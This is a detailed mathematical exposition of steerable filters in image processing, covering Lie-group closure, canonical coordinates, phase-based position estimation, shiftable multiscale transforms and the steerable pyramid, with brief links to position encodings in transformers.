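Hel-Or and Teo also give ways to make new subspaces from old ones. Joining two equivariant sets gives another, and so does multiplying every function in one by every function in the other. For example, the set {1, x} passes the test for translation, and multiplying by it repeatedly adds x², then x³ and so on. Their 1996 technical report, *A Common Framework for Steerability, Motion Estimation and Invariant Feature Detection*, extends the product rule to the responses themselves, which allows some nonlinear processing without losing equivariance.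 For example, we can combine the edge responses a and b into a² − b² and 2ab. If a is 3 and b is 4, these are −7 and 24, a vector of length 25 at 106 degrees, twice the original 53 degrees. This is the double-angle vector that Granlund used for lines.

### Growing a basis from one filter

The Gaussian example suggests a procedure, which Teo and Hel-Or develop in full in *Lie Generators for Computing Steerable Functions* (1998). It starts a collection with the filter to be steered, then repeatedly applies L to the newest function. Each result is added to the collection unless it is a weighted sum of the functions already there, in which case the procedure stops. All later results would be sums of the same functions, because applying L to a sum replaces each function in it with the next one in the sequence. The collection is then a basis, and no smaller one exists.

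Under translation, the function f(x) = (1 + cos x)² = 1.5 + 2 cos x + ½ cos 2x contains the frequencies 0, ±1 and ±2. f and its first four derivatives are linearly independent, but L⁵f = −5L³f − 4Lf, so these five functions span the subspace. The functions 1, cos x, sin x, cos 2x and sin 2x span the same subspace and can be used instead.

A filter with n basis functions needs at most n + 1 of these tests. With k parameters, each stage applies k generators, so the chain becomes a tree, and the number of tests is at most nk + 1.

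For a filter that no finite basis can steer, the exact procedure never stops. Teo and Hel-Or's numerical version stops when the part of a new function that the existing basis functions cannot reproduce falls below a threshold, or when the tree reaches a set depth. The resulting basis amounts to a Taylor expansion around the untransformed filter. It becomes less accurate as the transformation grows, unlike the truncated harmonics of the previous section, whose error is the same at every angle.

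### Every one-parameter group as a shift

In polar coordinates, rotation acts like translation because it adds a constant to the angle φ and leaves the radius r unchanged. The same is possible for any one-parameter group. Away from points that the transformation leaves fixed, there are coordinates u and v, called canonical coordinates, in which g(τ) replaces u with u − τ and leaves v unchanged.

| Transformation | Generator | Coordinate that shifts | Coordinate that stays fixed |
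|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −∂/∂φ | φ | r |
| Uniform enlargement by e^τ | −r·∂/∂r | ln r | φ |
| Stretch in x with an equal squeeze in y | −x·∂/∂x + y·∂/∂y | ½ ln(x/y) | xy |
| Shear of a moving image, x to x + τt | −t·∂/∂x | x/t | t |

The logarithm in the second row turns multiplication into addition. The stretch in the third row moves points along curves of constant xy. Michaelis and Sommer point out that the usual hyperbolic coordinates, √(x² − y²) and √(2xy), are not canonical for this transformation. The motion follows their grid lines, but its speed changes along the way, so equal values of τ do not give equal shifts. The shear comes from Krajsek and Mester's *An Unified Theory for Steerable and Quadrature Filters* (2006), which applies it to video. If time is treated as an extra dimension, a pattern that moves at constant speed is a sheared version of a stationary one.

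In canonical coordinates, the transformation becomes a shift along u, so we only need to find functions that are steerable under a shift. Substituting the formula for u then gives functions that are steerable under the original transformation. Each function can also have any profile in v, which is why a filter's radial shape doesn't affect how it steers in angle.

### The complete list of steerable spaces

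For a shift along x, the closure condition becomes dΦ/dx = −BΦ, whose solution is Φ(x) = e^(−xB)Φ(0). Every matrix B gives a solution, so there are infinitely many steerable sets, but many of them span the same subspace. Replacing Φ with PΦ, for any invertible matrix P, changes the basis but not its span, and replaces B with PBP⁻¹. Solving the equation for one B from each family of matrices related in this way is therefore enough.

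The Jordan decomposition provides these representatives. It uses a change of basis, possibly with complex numbers, to split any square matrix into blocks along its diagonal. Each block has a single eigenvalue repeated along its diagonal and ones just above the diagonal. A one-by-one block multiplies a function by the block's eigenvalue. A larger block also mixes neighbouring functions, and no change of basis removes this mixing.

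Write λ for an eigenvalue of −B. A block of size n then gives the functions

e^(λx), x·e^(λx), x²·e^(λx), …, xⁿ⁻¹·e^(λx).

Every finite-dimensional space that is steerable under shifts is a combination of these blocks. For real filters, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so the complex exponentials combine into sines and cosines.

| λ and block size | Real functions | What a shift does to the response vector |
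|---|---|---|
| 0, size 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| ±ik, size 1 | cos kx, sin kx | Turns it at a constant rate |
| Real and nonzero, size 1 | e^(λx) | Changes its length but not its direction |
| a ± ik, with a nonzero, size 1 | e^(ax)·cos kx, e^(ax)·sin kx | Turns it while its length grows or shrinks exponentially |
| 0, size n | 1, x, …, xⁿ⁻¹ | Moves it along a line or curve that runs off to infinity |
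| ±ik, size 2 | cos kx, sin kx, x·cos kx, x·sin kx | Turns it while its length eventually grows in proportion to the shift |

The entries in the last column assume a suitable basis and, for the larger blocks, a response that involves the powers of x.

Rotation allows far fewer possibilities because a full turn must return the filter to its original form. A factor such as φ or e^(aφ) would have a different value after 360 degrees. The table in *Canonical Decomposition of Steerable Functions* nevertheless lists powers of the angle for rotation. Hel-Or and Teo's 1998 conference paper gives the correct list, which contains only functions of the form ψ(r)·e^(ikφ), where k is a whole number. These are the angular harmonics, so the general theory gives Freeman and Adelson's result.

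### When the length stays constant

The usual reading of a response vector treats its length as pattern strength and its direction as the transformation parameter. This works only if the transformation does not change the length. Hel-Or and Teo's 1998 paper gives a test for any proposed invariant, a function h(v) of the responses that the transformation should not change. As the transformation proceeds, the response vector moves with velocity Bv, so h is invariant exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to Bv at every v.

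For the squared length, the gradient is 2v, so the condition becomes v·(Bv) = 0 for every v. This holds exactly when B is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The matrix [0 1; −1 0] is antisymmetric, but the matrix for 1 and x is not.

Whether B is antisymmetric depends on the basis as well as the subspace. Copies of the first derivative at 0 and 60 degrees span the same plane as copies at 0 and 90 degrees, so steering with them is still exact. For an edge of unit strength whose brightness rises fastest at angle ψ, the copies at 0 and 60 degrees give the responses cos ψ and cos(ψ − 60°). At ψ = 30° both are 0.87, so the response vector has length 1.22. At ψ = 120° they are −0.5 and 0.5, and the length is 0.71. As the patch turns, the vector traces an ellipse, although the strength of the edge stays the same. A linear change of coordinates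 turns the ellipse into a circle.

Such a change of coordinates is always possible when the group is compact, which means that its parameters cover a closed and bounded range. The rotation group is compact because a rotation by 360 degrees is the same as a rotation by 0. We can find the coordinates by averaging the squared length of the transformed response vector over all the transformations in the group. Applying a further transformation only reorders the terms of this average, so its value stays the same. The average can therefore serve as a new measure of squared length, and B is antisymmetric in any basis whose vectors have unit length and are at right angles under this measure.

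The space then splits into small independent parts, because the eigenvalues of a real antisymmetric matrix are imaginary or zero and its complex eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. *A Circular Argument* (2025) uses this standard fact to study how vision models encode position. Each pair of eigenvalues ±iω corresponds to a real plane, which e^(τB) rotates at the rate ω. Each zero eigenvalue corresponds to a line that the transformation leaves fixed. A part that no basis can split further is called irreducible. *Computation of minimal covariants bases for 2D coupled constitutive laws* (2020), a study of materials, notes that the irreducible parts for rotations of the plane have one or two dimensions. *Convex Hulls of Orbits and Orientations of a Moving Protein Domain* (2007) states the general rule that every finite-dimensional representation of a compact group splits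 into irreducible parts.

For the second derivative of a Gaussian, the space of filter responses splits into a line that rotation leaves fixed and a plane that it turns. In the previous section, copies of the filter at 0, 60 and 120 degrees gave responses of 4, 7 and −2 to a patch. Turning all three filters by 30 degrees changes the responses to 8, 2 and −1. Each set sums to 9, and the squares in each set sum to 69. The sum measures the part of the response vector along the fixed line. The rest of the vector lies in the plane, at right angles to that line. It has a constant length of √42, or about 6.5, and turns by 60 degrees when the filters turn by 30. The response vector therefore moves around a circle whose centre is not the origin, so its angle should be measured in the plane, after removing the constant part.

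More harmonics add more planes, each with its own rate of rotation. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, write the whole transformation as a row of two-by-two rotation blocks that turn by ω₁τ, ω₂τ and so on. A system with rates of 2 and 3 returns to its starting point after a full turn, but one with rates of 1 and 2π never does, so Cohen and Welling require whole-number rates to keep the group compact. The length in every plane is invariant, and so are certain differences between angles. For rates of 1 and 2, for instance, the second angle minus twice the first doesn't change when the pattern turns, so it describes the pattern itself.

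Cohen and Welling also explain why the plane, rather than either of its axes, is the natural unit. A rotation mixes the two coordinates, so neither coordinate alone describes a lasting property of the input. They trace this idea to what they call Weyl's principle, after the mathematician Hermann Weyl, which is that the elementary components of a system are the irreducible representations of its symmetry group. Engels and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about circles, but they define reducibility by a feature's statistics over many inputs. Weyl's principle concerns how a transformation changes the feature, and would apply even to a single input and its transformed copies.

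Rotations preserve length, so within any one plane the transformation changes only a vector's direction, while contrast changes only its length. Compactness guarantees this separation but is not necessary for it. For example, translation along an infinite line is not compact, but it rotates vectors in the plane spanned by cos kx and sin kx. The separation holds exactly when B is diagonalizable over the complex numbers and all its eigenvalues are imaginary or zero.

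### When a shift changes the length

The smallest space that breaks this condition consists of the functions 1 and x under translation. Applying L = −d/dx to 1 gives 0, and applying it to x gives −1, so

B = [0 0; −1 0].

This matrix is not antisymmetric. Its square is zero, so the exponential series stops after two terms and e^(τB) = [1 0; −τ 1]. The response to 1 is the pattern's total brightness, a. The response to x is the first moment, b, which is the sum of each brightness value times its position. When the pattern moves right by τ, a stays the same and b becomes b + τa.

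Two dots of brightness 1, at positions 2 and 4, give the response vector (2, 6), with length 6.3 and angle 71.6 degrees. Moving both dots one unit to the right gives (2, 8), with length 8.2 and angle 76.0 degrees. Moving them ten units from their original positions gives (2, 26), with length 26.1 and angle 85.6 degrees, and one more unit turns the vector by only 0.3 degrees. The orbit is a straight line, and the angle approaches 90 degrees without reaching it.

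The direction still encodes position here, because the ratio b/a is the average position of the brightness and doesn't depend on contrast. But the shift corresponds to the tangent of the angle, not to the angle itself, so equal shifts turn the vector by unequal angles. The length doesn't measure strength either, since moving the dots ten units made the vector four times as long without making them brighter. No change of basis can fix this, because under repeated shifts the vector grows without limit in every basis.

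There are still invariants, such as the total brightness, a. Adding the function x²/2 to the basis gives a third response, c, and Hel-Or and Teo's technical report derives a second invariant, ac − ½b². For the two dots, it is 2·10 − ½·36 = 2 before a shift of one unit and 2·17 − ½·64 = 2 after it. Dividing this invariant by ½a² gives the variance of the brightness about its centre, which a shift does not change.

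The single function e^(λx) is an even more extreme case. A shift by τ multiplies its response by e^(λτ), which has the same effect as a change in contrast. The direction therefore contains no information about position, and the length mixes position with contrast.

Both kinds of generator occur in transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer compares two words through the dot product of two vectors, and it needs a way to account for the words' positions. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this with matrices of the form e^(nωL), where n is a word's position. An antisymmetric L rotates the vectors in planes and preserves their lengths. With many planes and a particular spacing of the rates, this gives the widely used Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE). If L is instead a matrix A with A² =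 0, the exponential is 1 + nωA, as it was for the functions 1 and x, and it changes lengths. Zhang and colleagues derive ALiBi from this form, which adds a penalty proportional to the distance between two words. In both schemes, position affects the comparison only through how far apart the words are, so a model can use relative position without preserving length.

*A Circular Argument* applies the same split into planes to LieRE, an encoding with learned generators. With a single generator, LieRE is equivalent to RoPE with learned rates, because the rest of the model can absorb the change of basis. But engineers choose the form of the generator in RoPE and ALiBi, so we can't infer from these schemes which kind of space a network will form by itself.

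### Several parameters at once

A transformation with several parameters has one generator for each parameter. The closure theorem extends directly to this case. A set of functions is equivariant exactly when every generator Lᵢ has its own matrix Bᵢ with LᵢΦ = BᵢΦ, and the interpolation matrix is a product of the exponentials e^(τᵢBᵢ). Constructing such sets is harder than with one parameter, because the commutation relations among the matrices must correspond to those among the generators.

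The easy case is a group whose transformations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. For example, rotating an image and then enlarging it about the same point gives the same result as enlarging it first. Two generators commute exactly when their Lie bracket, L₁L₂ − L₂L₁, is zero. Hel-Or and Teo show that a two-parameter commuting group has coordinates in which the transformations are independent shifts. For rotation and enlargement, these coordinates are φ and ln r. The steerable functions are then products of the steerable functions for each shift. Because an image has only two dimensions, it allows at most two independent shifts of this kind.

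Michaelis and Sommer treat the same case but also require the two sets of coordinate lines to cross at right angles. They list three suitable pairs, but the third doesn't qualify because its generators don't commute. It combines the stretch along the axes described above, generated by x·∂/∂x − y·∂/∂y, with a similar stretch along the diagonals, generated by y·∂/∂x + x·∂/∂y. The bracket of these generators is twice the generator of rotation, not zero. The lines of the usual hyperbolic coordinates do cross at right angles, but the coordinates are not canonical for either stretch.

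Enlargement and translation don't commute either. Starting from position 1, doubling and then adding 1 gives 3, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 4. Both operations still turn any combination of the functions 1 and x into another such combination, so a steerable basis can exist without commutation. But no common set of coordinates makes both operations shifts, so we lose the ready-made list of solutions.

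Hel-Or and Teo handle this by solving the problem for the largest commuting part of the group, then discarding whatever the remaining generators do not preserve. For translations and rotations of the plane, the translations alone allow products of powers and exponentials, such as xᵖy^q·e^(αx+βy). Each application of the rotation generator to one of these raises the power of x or y, so no finite-dimensional space containing the exponentials is closed under rotation, and only polynomials remain. For example, the terms xᵖy^q with p + q up to 3 span a ten-dimensional equivariant space.

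Apart from constant filters, no finite set of filters gives an exact response vector whose length is invariant to both shifts and rotations of the plane. A wave such as cos kx belongs to a space in which shifts preserve length, but rotating it gives waves in infinitely many directions, which no finite set of filters can span. A polynomial space is closed under both shifts and rotations, but shifts can change the lengths of its vectors without limit.

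Rotations in three dimensions don't commute, but they form a compact group. Michaelis and Sommer mention that spherical harmonics, the counterpart of angular harmonics on a sphere, can steer them, but don't work out a general method. Krajsek and Mester give one based on a Casimir operator C, a combination of products of generators that commutes with every transformation g in the group. For three-dimensional rotations, C is L₁² + L₂² + L₃². If a function b satisfies Cb = αb, then C(gb) = g(Cb) = α(gb), so every transformed version of b has the same eigenvalue α. All the functions with one eigenvalue therefore form an equivariant set.

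For functions on a sphere, these sets contain 1, 3, 5, 7, ... spherical harmonics. The responses of the set of three form a 3D vector that turns with the object and keeps its length. Spinning the object about this vector does not change the three responses, so the vector's direction gives only two of the three parameters of a rotation. Recovering the third requires further responses.

### How far the three theories reach

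The theory of Michaelis and Sommer covers all one-parameter groups and some commuting pairs. It gives an orthogonal basis of waves in the canonical coordinates, with the same formulas for every filter. But it leaves out the larger Jordan blocks, which involve functions such as x that are not finite sums of waves. Hel-Or and Teo include these blocks, and so cover the polynomial filters that engineers use to measure moments. They classify the spaces completely for commutative groups, but for other groups they offer only the method of elimination and the branching tree. Krajsek and Mester add a systematic construction for compact non-commutative groups.

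Krajsek and Mester also report that Teo and Hel-Or's procedure can fail. Their example is e^(−x²) under rotation, a soft vertical bar of infinite length. Applying the generator repeatedly keeps producing new functions, so the procedure never finishes. In polar coordinates, the function is e^(−r²/2)·e^(−(r²/2)·cos 2φ). The second factor contains every even angular harmonic, so the count T from the previous section is infinite. Krajsek and Mester first approximate the filter with a finite number of basis functions, then steer the approximation.

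The example is correct, but it doesn't contradict the closure theorem, and Teo and Hel-Or had already said that their procedure need not terminate for a function that is not steerable. Krajsek and Mester's remedy also resembles one that Hel-Or and Teo's technical report had proposed ten years earlier. The example does show that repeated differentiation is a poor way to discover whether an unfamiliar filter is steerable, because even after a hundred independent results, the next one might still complete the basis.

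Krajsek and Mester's claim to cover every Lie group is too broad. For groups that are neither compact nor commuting, they recommend polynomials because, they say, a transformation never changes the order of a polynomial term. That is true of shifts, rotations, stretches and shears, but a change of perspective can turn x into x/(1 + τx), which is not a polynomial. They also state that commuting groups have representations that preserve length, and use this to build filters with an invariant energy. Only some representations of these groups preserve length, and the one formed by the functions 1 and x does not.

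According to *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025), Taco Cohen and colleagues built on Krajsek and Mester's framework in 2019 to develop a general theory of neural networks whose layers are equivariant by design, and Gabriele Cesa and colleagues extended the construction in 2022 to rotations, shifts and reflections in any number of dimensions.

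## Steering phase, position and scale

A shift rotates vectors in the plane spanned by cos kx and sin kx without changing their lengths, but these waves extend across the whole image. A local filter has to fade out a short distance from its centre, so a shift rotates its response vector only approximately. The approximation is still good enough to measure movements smaller than a pixel.

### Phase from a pair of filters

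Suppose the brightness of a patch varies as A·cos(2πx/λ + φ), where x is the distance from the centre of the filter, λ is the wavelength and A is the contrast. The phase φ is 0 degrees if the centre is at a crest, 180 degrees if it is at a trough, and 90 or 270 degrees if it is halfway between a crest and a trough.

One filter is not enough to measure phase. For a wave with contrast A and phase φ, a cosine filter under a smooth window gives a response proportional to A·cos φ, so a weak response could mean either that the contrast is low or that the filter's centre lies halfway between a crest and a trough. Its quadrature partner, a sine under the same kind of window, gives a response proportional to A·sin φ, given a suitable choice of sign. If the two filters are equally sensitive, their responses are the coordinates of a vector whose length is proportional to A and whose angle is φ. The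 squared length, called the local energy, resembles responses found in the visual cortex.

The Hilbert transform turns a filter into its quadrature partner. It turns a symmetric filter, which responds best to lines, into an antisymmetric one, which responds best to edges.

### Seven filters for every orientation and phase

Freeman and Adelson designed a pair of filters that can be steered in both orientation and phase. The symmetric filter, G₂, is the second derivative of a Gaussian and needs three basis filters. The exact Hilbert transform of G₂ is not a polynomial times a Gaussian, so they approximated it with the best-fitting third-order polynomial with only odd terms, multiplied by a Gaussian. This filter, H₂, needs four basis filters. Freeman reports that the error has 1 per cent of the signal's power, or about 10 per cent of its amplitude.

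The filter with orientation θ and phase φ is

F(θ, φ) = cos φ · G₂(θ) + sin φ · H₂(θ).

Seven fixed filters, three for G₂ and four for H₂, are enough to produce every combination of orientation and phase. G₂ contains the angular frequencies 0 and ±2, and H₂ contains ±1 and ±3, so together they contain each integer frequency from −3 to 3 once.

A dark line gives a strong positive response in G₂ and none in H₂, so its phase is 0 degrees. A light line has a phase of 180 degrees, and an edge has a phase of 90 or −90 degrees, depending on which side is darker. Contours between these types have intermediate phases.

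Freeman tested the pair by substituting it for the filters in the Canny edge detector and keeping the later stages. On a picture of a filled circle and an outlined square, the original detector marked each line of the square twice, once on either side of its true position. The new version looked for peaks in the energy and marked each line once, in the right place. Freeman also measured the phase every four pixels along the brim of a hat in a photograph. The brim began as a light line, turned into an edge, became a light line again, faded, and ended as an edge. Because the phase varied along this one boundary, a program that assumed every contour was an edge would have put parts of it in the wrong place.

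The sign of the phase depends on an arbitrary choice between two opposite directions for the same line. Rotating both filters by 180 degrees leaves G₂ unchanged but reverses the sign of H₂, so a line at 20 degrees with a phase of 60 degrees is the same pattern as a line at 200 degrees with a phase of −60 degrees. We can fix the sign by allowing only orientations from 0 to 180 degrees, but then it flips abruptly when a rotating pattern passes the end of that range. Freeman dealt with the ambiguity by entering every measurement in his histograms twice, once with each sign.

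### From phase to position

Moving the wave by a distance d changes its phase by 2πd/λ radians, or 360d/λ degrees, where λ is the wavelength. For example, a wave with a wavelength of 30 pixels might give responses of 8.66 and 5.00, which form a vector with a length of 10 and an angle of 30 degrees. Moving the wave one pixel to the left changes the responses to 7.43 and 6.69. The length is still 10, but the angle is now 42 degrees. The difference of 12 degrees is one thirtieth of a cycle, so the shift is one thirtieth of the wavelength, or one pixel.

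The calculation also works for fractions of a pixel and doesn't depend on contrast. However, it gives the shift only up to a whole number of wavelengths. If the wave moves 20 pixels to the left, the phase changes by 240 degrees, which looks the same as a move of 10 pixels to the right. A program that assumes the smallest possible shift is right only for shifts of less than 15 pixels. Programs that compare two views of a scene therefore often start with coarse filters, whose long wavelengths allow large shifts, and then refine the estimate with finer ones.

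Changing the phase can also move things in a picture. In *Phase-Based Video Motion Processing*, Wadhwa, Rubinstein and colleagues split each frame of a video into responses from many local quadrature pairs, measured how the phases changed over time, multiplied those changes and rebuilt the frames. In one of their videos, this made a crane's imperceptible swaying in the wind visible. They changed only the angles of the response vectors, and the crane's position changed accordingly, which is more direct evidence that the angle encodes position than a correlation would be.

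### Why the rule is only approximate

For a single wave and an ideal quadrature pair, the rule is exact. Real patches and real filters depart from it in several ways.

When a pattern moves, the filter's window stays still, so part of the pattern leaves the window and something else enters from the other side. Fleet and Jepson point out in *Stability of Phase Information* that the usual justification, the Fourier shift theorem, therefore doesn't strictly apply to local filters. Wadhwa and colleagues faced a related limit, because changing a filter's phase moves the wave inside the window but not the window itself. They estimated how far a single bright point could move before the window cut its amplitude to 61 per cent. The limit is a quarter of a wavelength for filters one octave wide, whose highest frequency is about twice their lowest, and half a wavelength for filters half an octave wide,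 which have broader windows.

If one filter in the pair is more sensitive than the other, or responds to uniform brightness, a moving wave traces an ellipse or an off-centre circle instead of a circle around the origin, so equal shifts turn the vector by unequal angles. This happens even with Gabor filters, a popular choice made by multiplying a cosine and a sine by a Gaussian, because the two filters' spectra differ slightly. Hansen, Daniilidis and Sommer analysed the response of a Gabor pair to a pure wave in *Optimization of Stereo Disparity Estimation Using the Instantaneous Frequency*. In one unfavourable case, the wavelength calculated from the changing phase ranged from 25 per cent below the true value to 33 per cent above it as the wave passed.

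Most patches also contain a mixture of wavelengths, so it isn't obvious which one to use in the formula. The simplest choice is the wavelength to which the filter is tuned. If the filter is tuned to 50 pixels and the actual wavelength is 30, a phase change of 12 degrees gives a shift of 1.67 pixels instead of 1. A better choice is the local frequency, the rate at which the phase changes with position at that point in the image. With responses a and b, and a′ and b′ for their slopes, the local frequency is

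(a·b′ − b·a′) / (a² + b²).

In *Stable Estimation of Image Orientation*, Haglund and Fleet use the basis responses and their slopes to steer the local frequency along with the phase.

Hansen and colleagues compared the two choices on a wave with a wavelength of 30 pixels and a true shift of one pixel, using filters tuned to wavelengths between 10 and 63 pixels. They also stretched one view relative to the other, as happens when two cameras look at a sloping surface. The error ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent with the tuned wavelength, but stayed between 5 and 7 per cent with the local frequency, and the stretch caused most of that smaller error. The tuned wavelength was more accurate only when it nearly matched the wave's actual wavelength.

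The formula for local frequency divides by the energy, so it becomes unreliable where the energy approaches zero. This can happen even in a patch with strong contrast. For example, two equally strong waves with wavelengths of 28 and 32 pixels cancel at regular intervals, and the phase of their sum jumps by 180 degrees at each cancellation. Fleet and Jepson call such points phase singularities. To avoid the unreliable regions around them, they discard measurements where the local frequency lies outside the filter's range or the amplitude changes unusually fast. Outside these regions, they found that a small change in the pattern's size usually alters the phase very little, while the amplitude is less dependable. Their predictions for random noise closely matched measurements on natural images.

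### Sampling a shift without losing it

A coarse filter's response changes slowly from one pixel to the next, so we rarely need to keep it at every pixel. Keeping fewer samples saves memory, but the result may then depend on where the pattern lies relative to the sampled positions. *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) gives a precise condition for avoiding this. It calls a set of samples shiftable if the filter's response at any position is a weighted sum of the samples, with weights that depend only on the position. This is the steering condition with position in place of angle.

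The minimum number of samples is derived the same way as the minimum number of basis filters. A signal that repeats after a fixed length needs at least as many samples as the filter has frequencies. With too few samples, two different waves can have the same values at every sampled position, and no later calculation can separate them. This effect is called aliasing.

Wavelet transforms, which were becoming popular at the time, usually fail this test. They split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail, and the most compact ones are critically sampled, meaning they produce exactly as many numbers as the signal contains. The simplest, the Haar transform, groups the samples in pairs and records the sum and the difference of each pair, divided by √2. For the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, all four differences are zero. If the signal moves one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1,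 0, 0, 0, and two of the differences become −0.71 and 0.71. Half the signal's energy has moved into the band of fine detail, although the pattern is the same.

The difference filter contains seven of the eight possible frequencies in a signal of this length, but the transform keeps only four differences. Simoncelli and colleagues show that critically sampled wavelets all have this shortage unless their filters have perfectly sharp frequency cutoffs, which would make them infinitely long. The transform as a whole loses no information, because the aliasing errors in different bands cancel when the bands are recombined. But a single band doesn't contain enough information to calculate its responses at intermediate positions.

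Simoncelli and colleagues also prove that, with evenly spaced samples, a band is shiftable exactly when the sum of its squared samples stays the same under every shift of every input. If we treat the samples as a vector, shifting the input can change its direction but not its length. In a band that isn't shiftable, the length depends on the pattern's position as well as its strength.

The same problem occurs in convolutional networks, which apply learned filters at every position but often discard most of the positions between layers. According to *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), if the responses are shiftable, their sum over the remaining positions doesn't change when the input shifts. The nonlinear operations between layers can introduce new high frequencies, and therefore new aliasing. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes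 networks that prevent aliasing both when they discard positions and when they apply nonlinear operations, which makes them invariant even to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. If a response vector in an ordinary network moves irregularly as the input shifts, sampling may be the cause, and the feature may still encode position.

### The steerable pyramid

Simoncelli and colleagues used these results to design the steerable pyramid, a transform that is shiftable in both position and orientation. It works as follows:

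1. Set aside the very finest detail, which the oriented filters do not cover.
2. Apply four oriented filters, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and keep their responses at every pixel. Each filter varies with angle as cos³θ, which contains the harmonics ±1 and ±3, so four copies are enough to steer it.
3. Blur the image enough to prevent aliasing, then keep every second pixel in each direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller image, and continue until only a small, blurred image remains.

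The first level produces four numbers per pixel of the original image. Each later level has a quarter as many pixels as the one before, so the total is 4 × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 5⅓ numbers per original pixel, not counting the detail set aside at the start. A critically sampled wavelet transform produces one number per pixel. *The Steerable Pyramid* (Simoncelli and Freeman, 1995) gives the total for k orientations as 4k/3.

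Measuring phase requires more filters, because each filter needs a quadrature partner. The exact partner of the cos³θ filter varies with angle as |cos³θ|, which has infinitely many harmonics, so Simoncelli and colleagues approximate it with five basis filters. Wadhwa and colleagues used a version that produces a pair of responses at each of four orientations, giving about 12 numbers per pixel. Their half-octave filters use eight orientations and produce 33 numbers per pixel.

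To show why the extra numbers are useful, Simoncelli and colleagues took two pictures of random dots that were identical except that a central rectangle had moved sideways by one pixel. They tried to recover the movement from a single band of each transform. The pyramid band gave a good estimate, but the wavelet band gave a poor one because the shift had also moved the rectangle's energy between bands. A better matching method would not have helped, since aliasing had destroyed the information within the band.

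### Steering size

Enlarging a pattern about the filter's centre by a factor s shifts it by ln s along the coordinate ln r, so the waves needed to steer size are waves in ln r. Michaelis and Sommer also divide the weights of an enlarged filter by s, which keeps the sum of their squares constant. In two dimensions, this leads to pairs of basis functions of the form

cos(k ln r)/r and sin(k ln r)/r,

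each multiplied by any function of angle. Enlarging the patch turns the pair's response vector by k·ln s. With k = 5, making a pattern 20 per cent larger turns the vector by 52 degrees, whatever size it was to begin with.

The vector also gets longer. The enlarged patch covers s² times the area, and the falling weights of the basis functions cancel only one factor of s, so a pattern that is 20 per cent larger gives a vector that is 20 per cent longer. The vector's direction still encodes size, but its length depends on both the size and the strength of the pattern. Weights that fall as 1/r² would cancel both factors of s, but they would also rise more steeply near the centre.

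Even with weights of 1/r, the basis functions have a singularity at the centre, where they become infinitely large and oscillate infinitely fast. For k = 5, one full cycle runs from a radius of 1 down to 0.28, the next from 0.28 to 0.08, and so on without end, so no grid of pixels can represent every cycle.

Michaelis and Sommer answer that the basis functions matter only through their dot products with actual filters, and actual filters are finite at the centre. They replace r with e^t, so that t is the logarithm of the radius, and multiply the filter by e^t to account for the area. The dot products then become an ordinary Fourier transform. The Gaussian e^(−r²), for example, becomes a single hump that peaks at a radius of about 0.7 and fades on both sides. It fades towards the centre because a small disk has little area. Less than 0.1 per cent of the Gaussian's energy lies within a radius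 of 0.018, so we can ignore that part.

Enlargements do not form a compact group, so we have to choose a finite range of sizes. Suppose we want to enlarge the Gaussian by up to four times. The hump extends from about t = −4 to t = 1, and the largest enlargement moves it to the right by ln 4, or about 1.4, so an interval of length 6.4 is long enough. If we treat the ends of this interval as joined, the hump has an ordinary Fourier series. The constant term and the first three pairs of waves contain about 99.5 per cent of its energy, so seven basis functions steer the Gaussian over the fourfold range with an error of about 7 per cent in amplitude.

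Simoncelli and colleagues had dealt with the singularity by working with the filter's frequencies instead of its radii, and by replacing the logarithm with a similar function that is linear near zero. As a result, their filters at different scales are only approximately enlarged copies of one another. In a one-dimensional test, they calculated the responses at 128 scales from six filters. Michaelis and Sommer avoid the distortion by sampling at evenly spaced values of ln r and starting a short distance from the centre. Any detail closer in is too fine for even the smallest filter in the range.

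The six-filter transform keeps its responses at every position, which is hard to avoid. Shiftability with fewer positions requires filters that cover a limited range of frequencies, and with only a few sampled scales it requires filters of limited extent in space. No filter can meet both requirements exactly, because a filter that covers a limited range of frequencies must extend over the whole line. A transform can therefore be exactly shiftable in both position and scale only if it keeps every sample of at least one of them.

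## Reading the transformation parameter from the responses

Steering computes the filter response at a given angle, while measurement uses the basis responses to find the angle of peak response. For the edge with basis responses of 3 and 4, the response vector has length 5 and direction 53.1 degrees, which together determine the response at every other angle. At 30 degrees, which is 23.1 degrees from the peak, the response should be 5 · cos 23.1° = 4.60. The steering formula gives the same value, since 3 cos 30° + 4 sin 30° = 4.60.

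The steering formula is exact for every patch, so this agreement isn't evidence that the patch contains an edge. A patch of gravel would also give two responses, a direction and a correct prediction for 30 degrees. Whether the direction matches the angle of anything in the image depends on what the patch contains.

### How noise becomes error in the angle

Suppose each response has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error has a part along the response vector, which changes only its length, and a perpendicular part, which rotates it. A perpendicular error of 0.5 at the end of a vector of length 5 rotates it by about 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The angular error in radians is roughly the noise divided by the vector's length.

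If the contrast of the edge falls to a tenth, the responses become 0.3 and 0.4 and the length becomes 0.5, while the noise stays the same. The rule then gives 57 degrees, which is too large for the approximation to hold, but the direction is certainly unreliable. In 16 per cent of measurements, the noise along the true vector is large enough to put the measured direction more than 90 degrees from the true one. The measured length isn't a clear sign of this either, because a blank patch with the same noise produces vectors with an average length of 0.63, longer than the faint edge's true vector. Length is therefore informative only when compared with the noise level.

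Using more harmonics reduces the error. When a pattern turns by some angle, the vector for its nth harmonic turns by n times that angle, so the same sideways error corresponds to a smaller error in the pattern's angle. Püspöki, Fageot and colleagues, in *Angular Accuracy of Steerable Feature Detectors*, derived a limit on the accuracy of any method that is correct on average. If every harmonic has the same noise σ in each of its two responses, the variance of the estimated angle is at least

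σ² / (r₁² + 4r₂² + 9r₃² + … + n²rₙ²),

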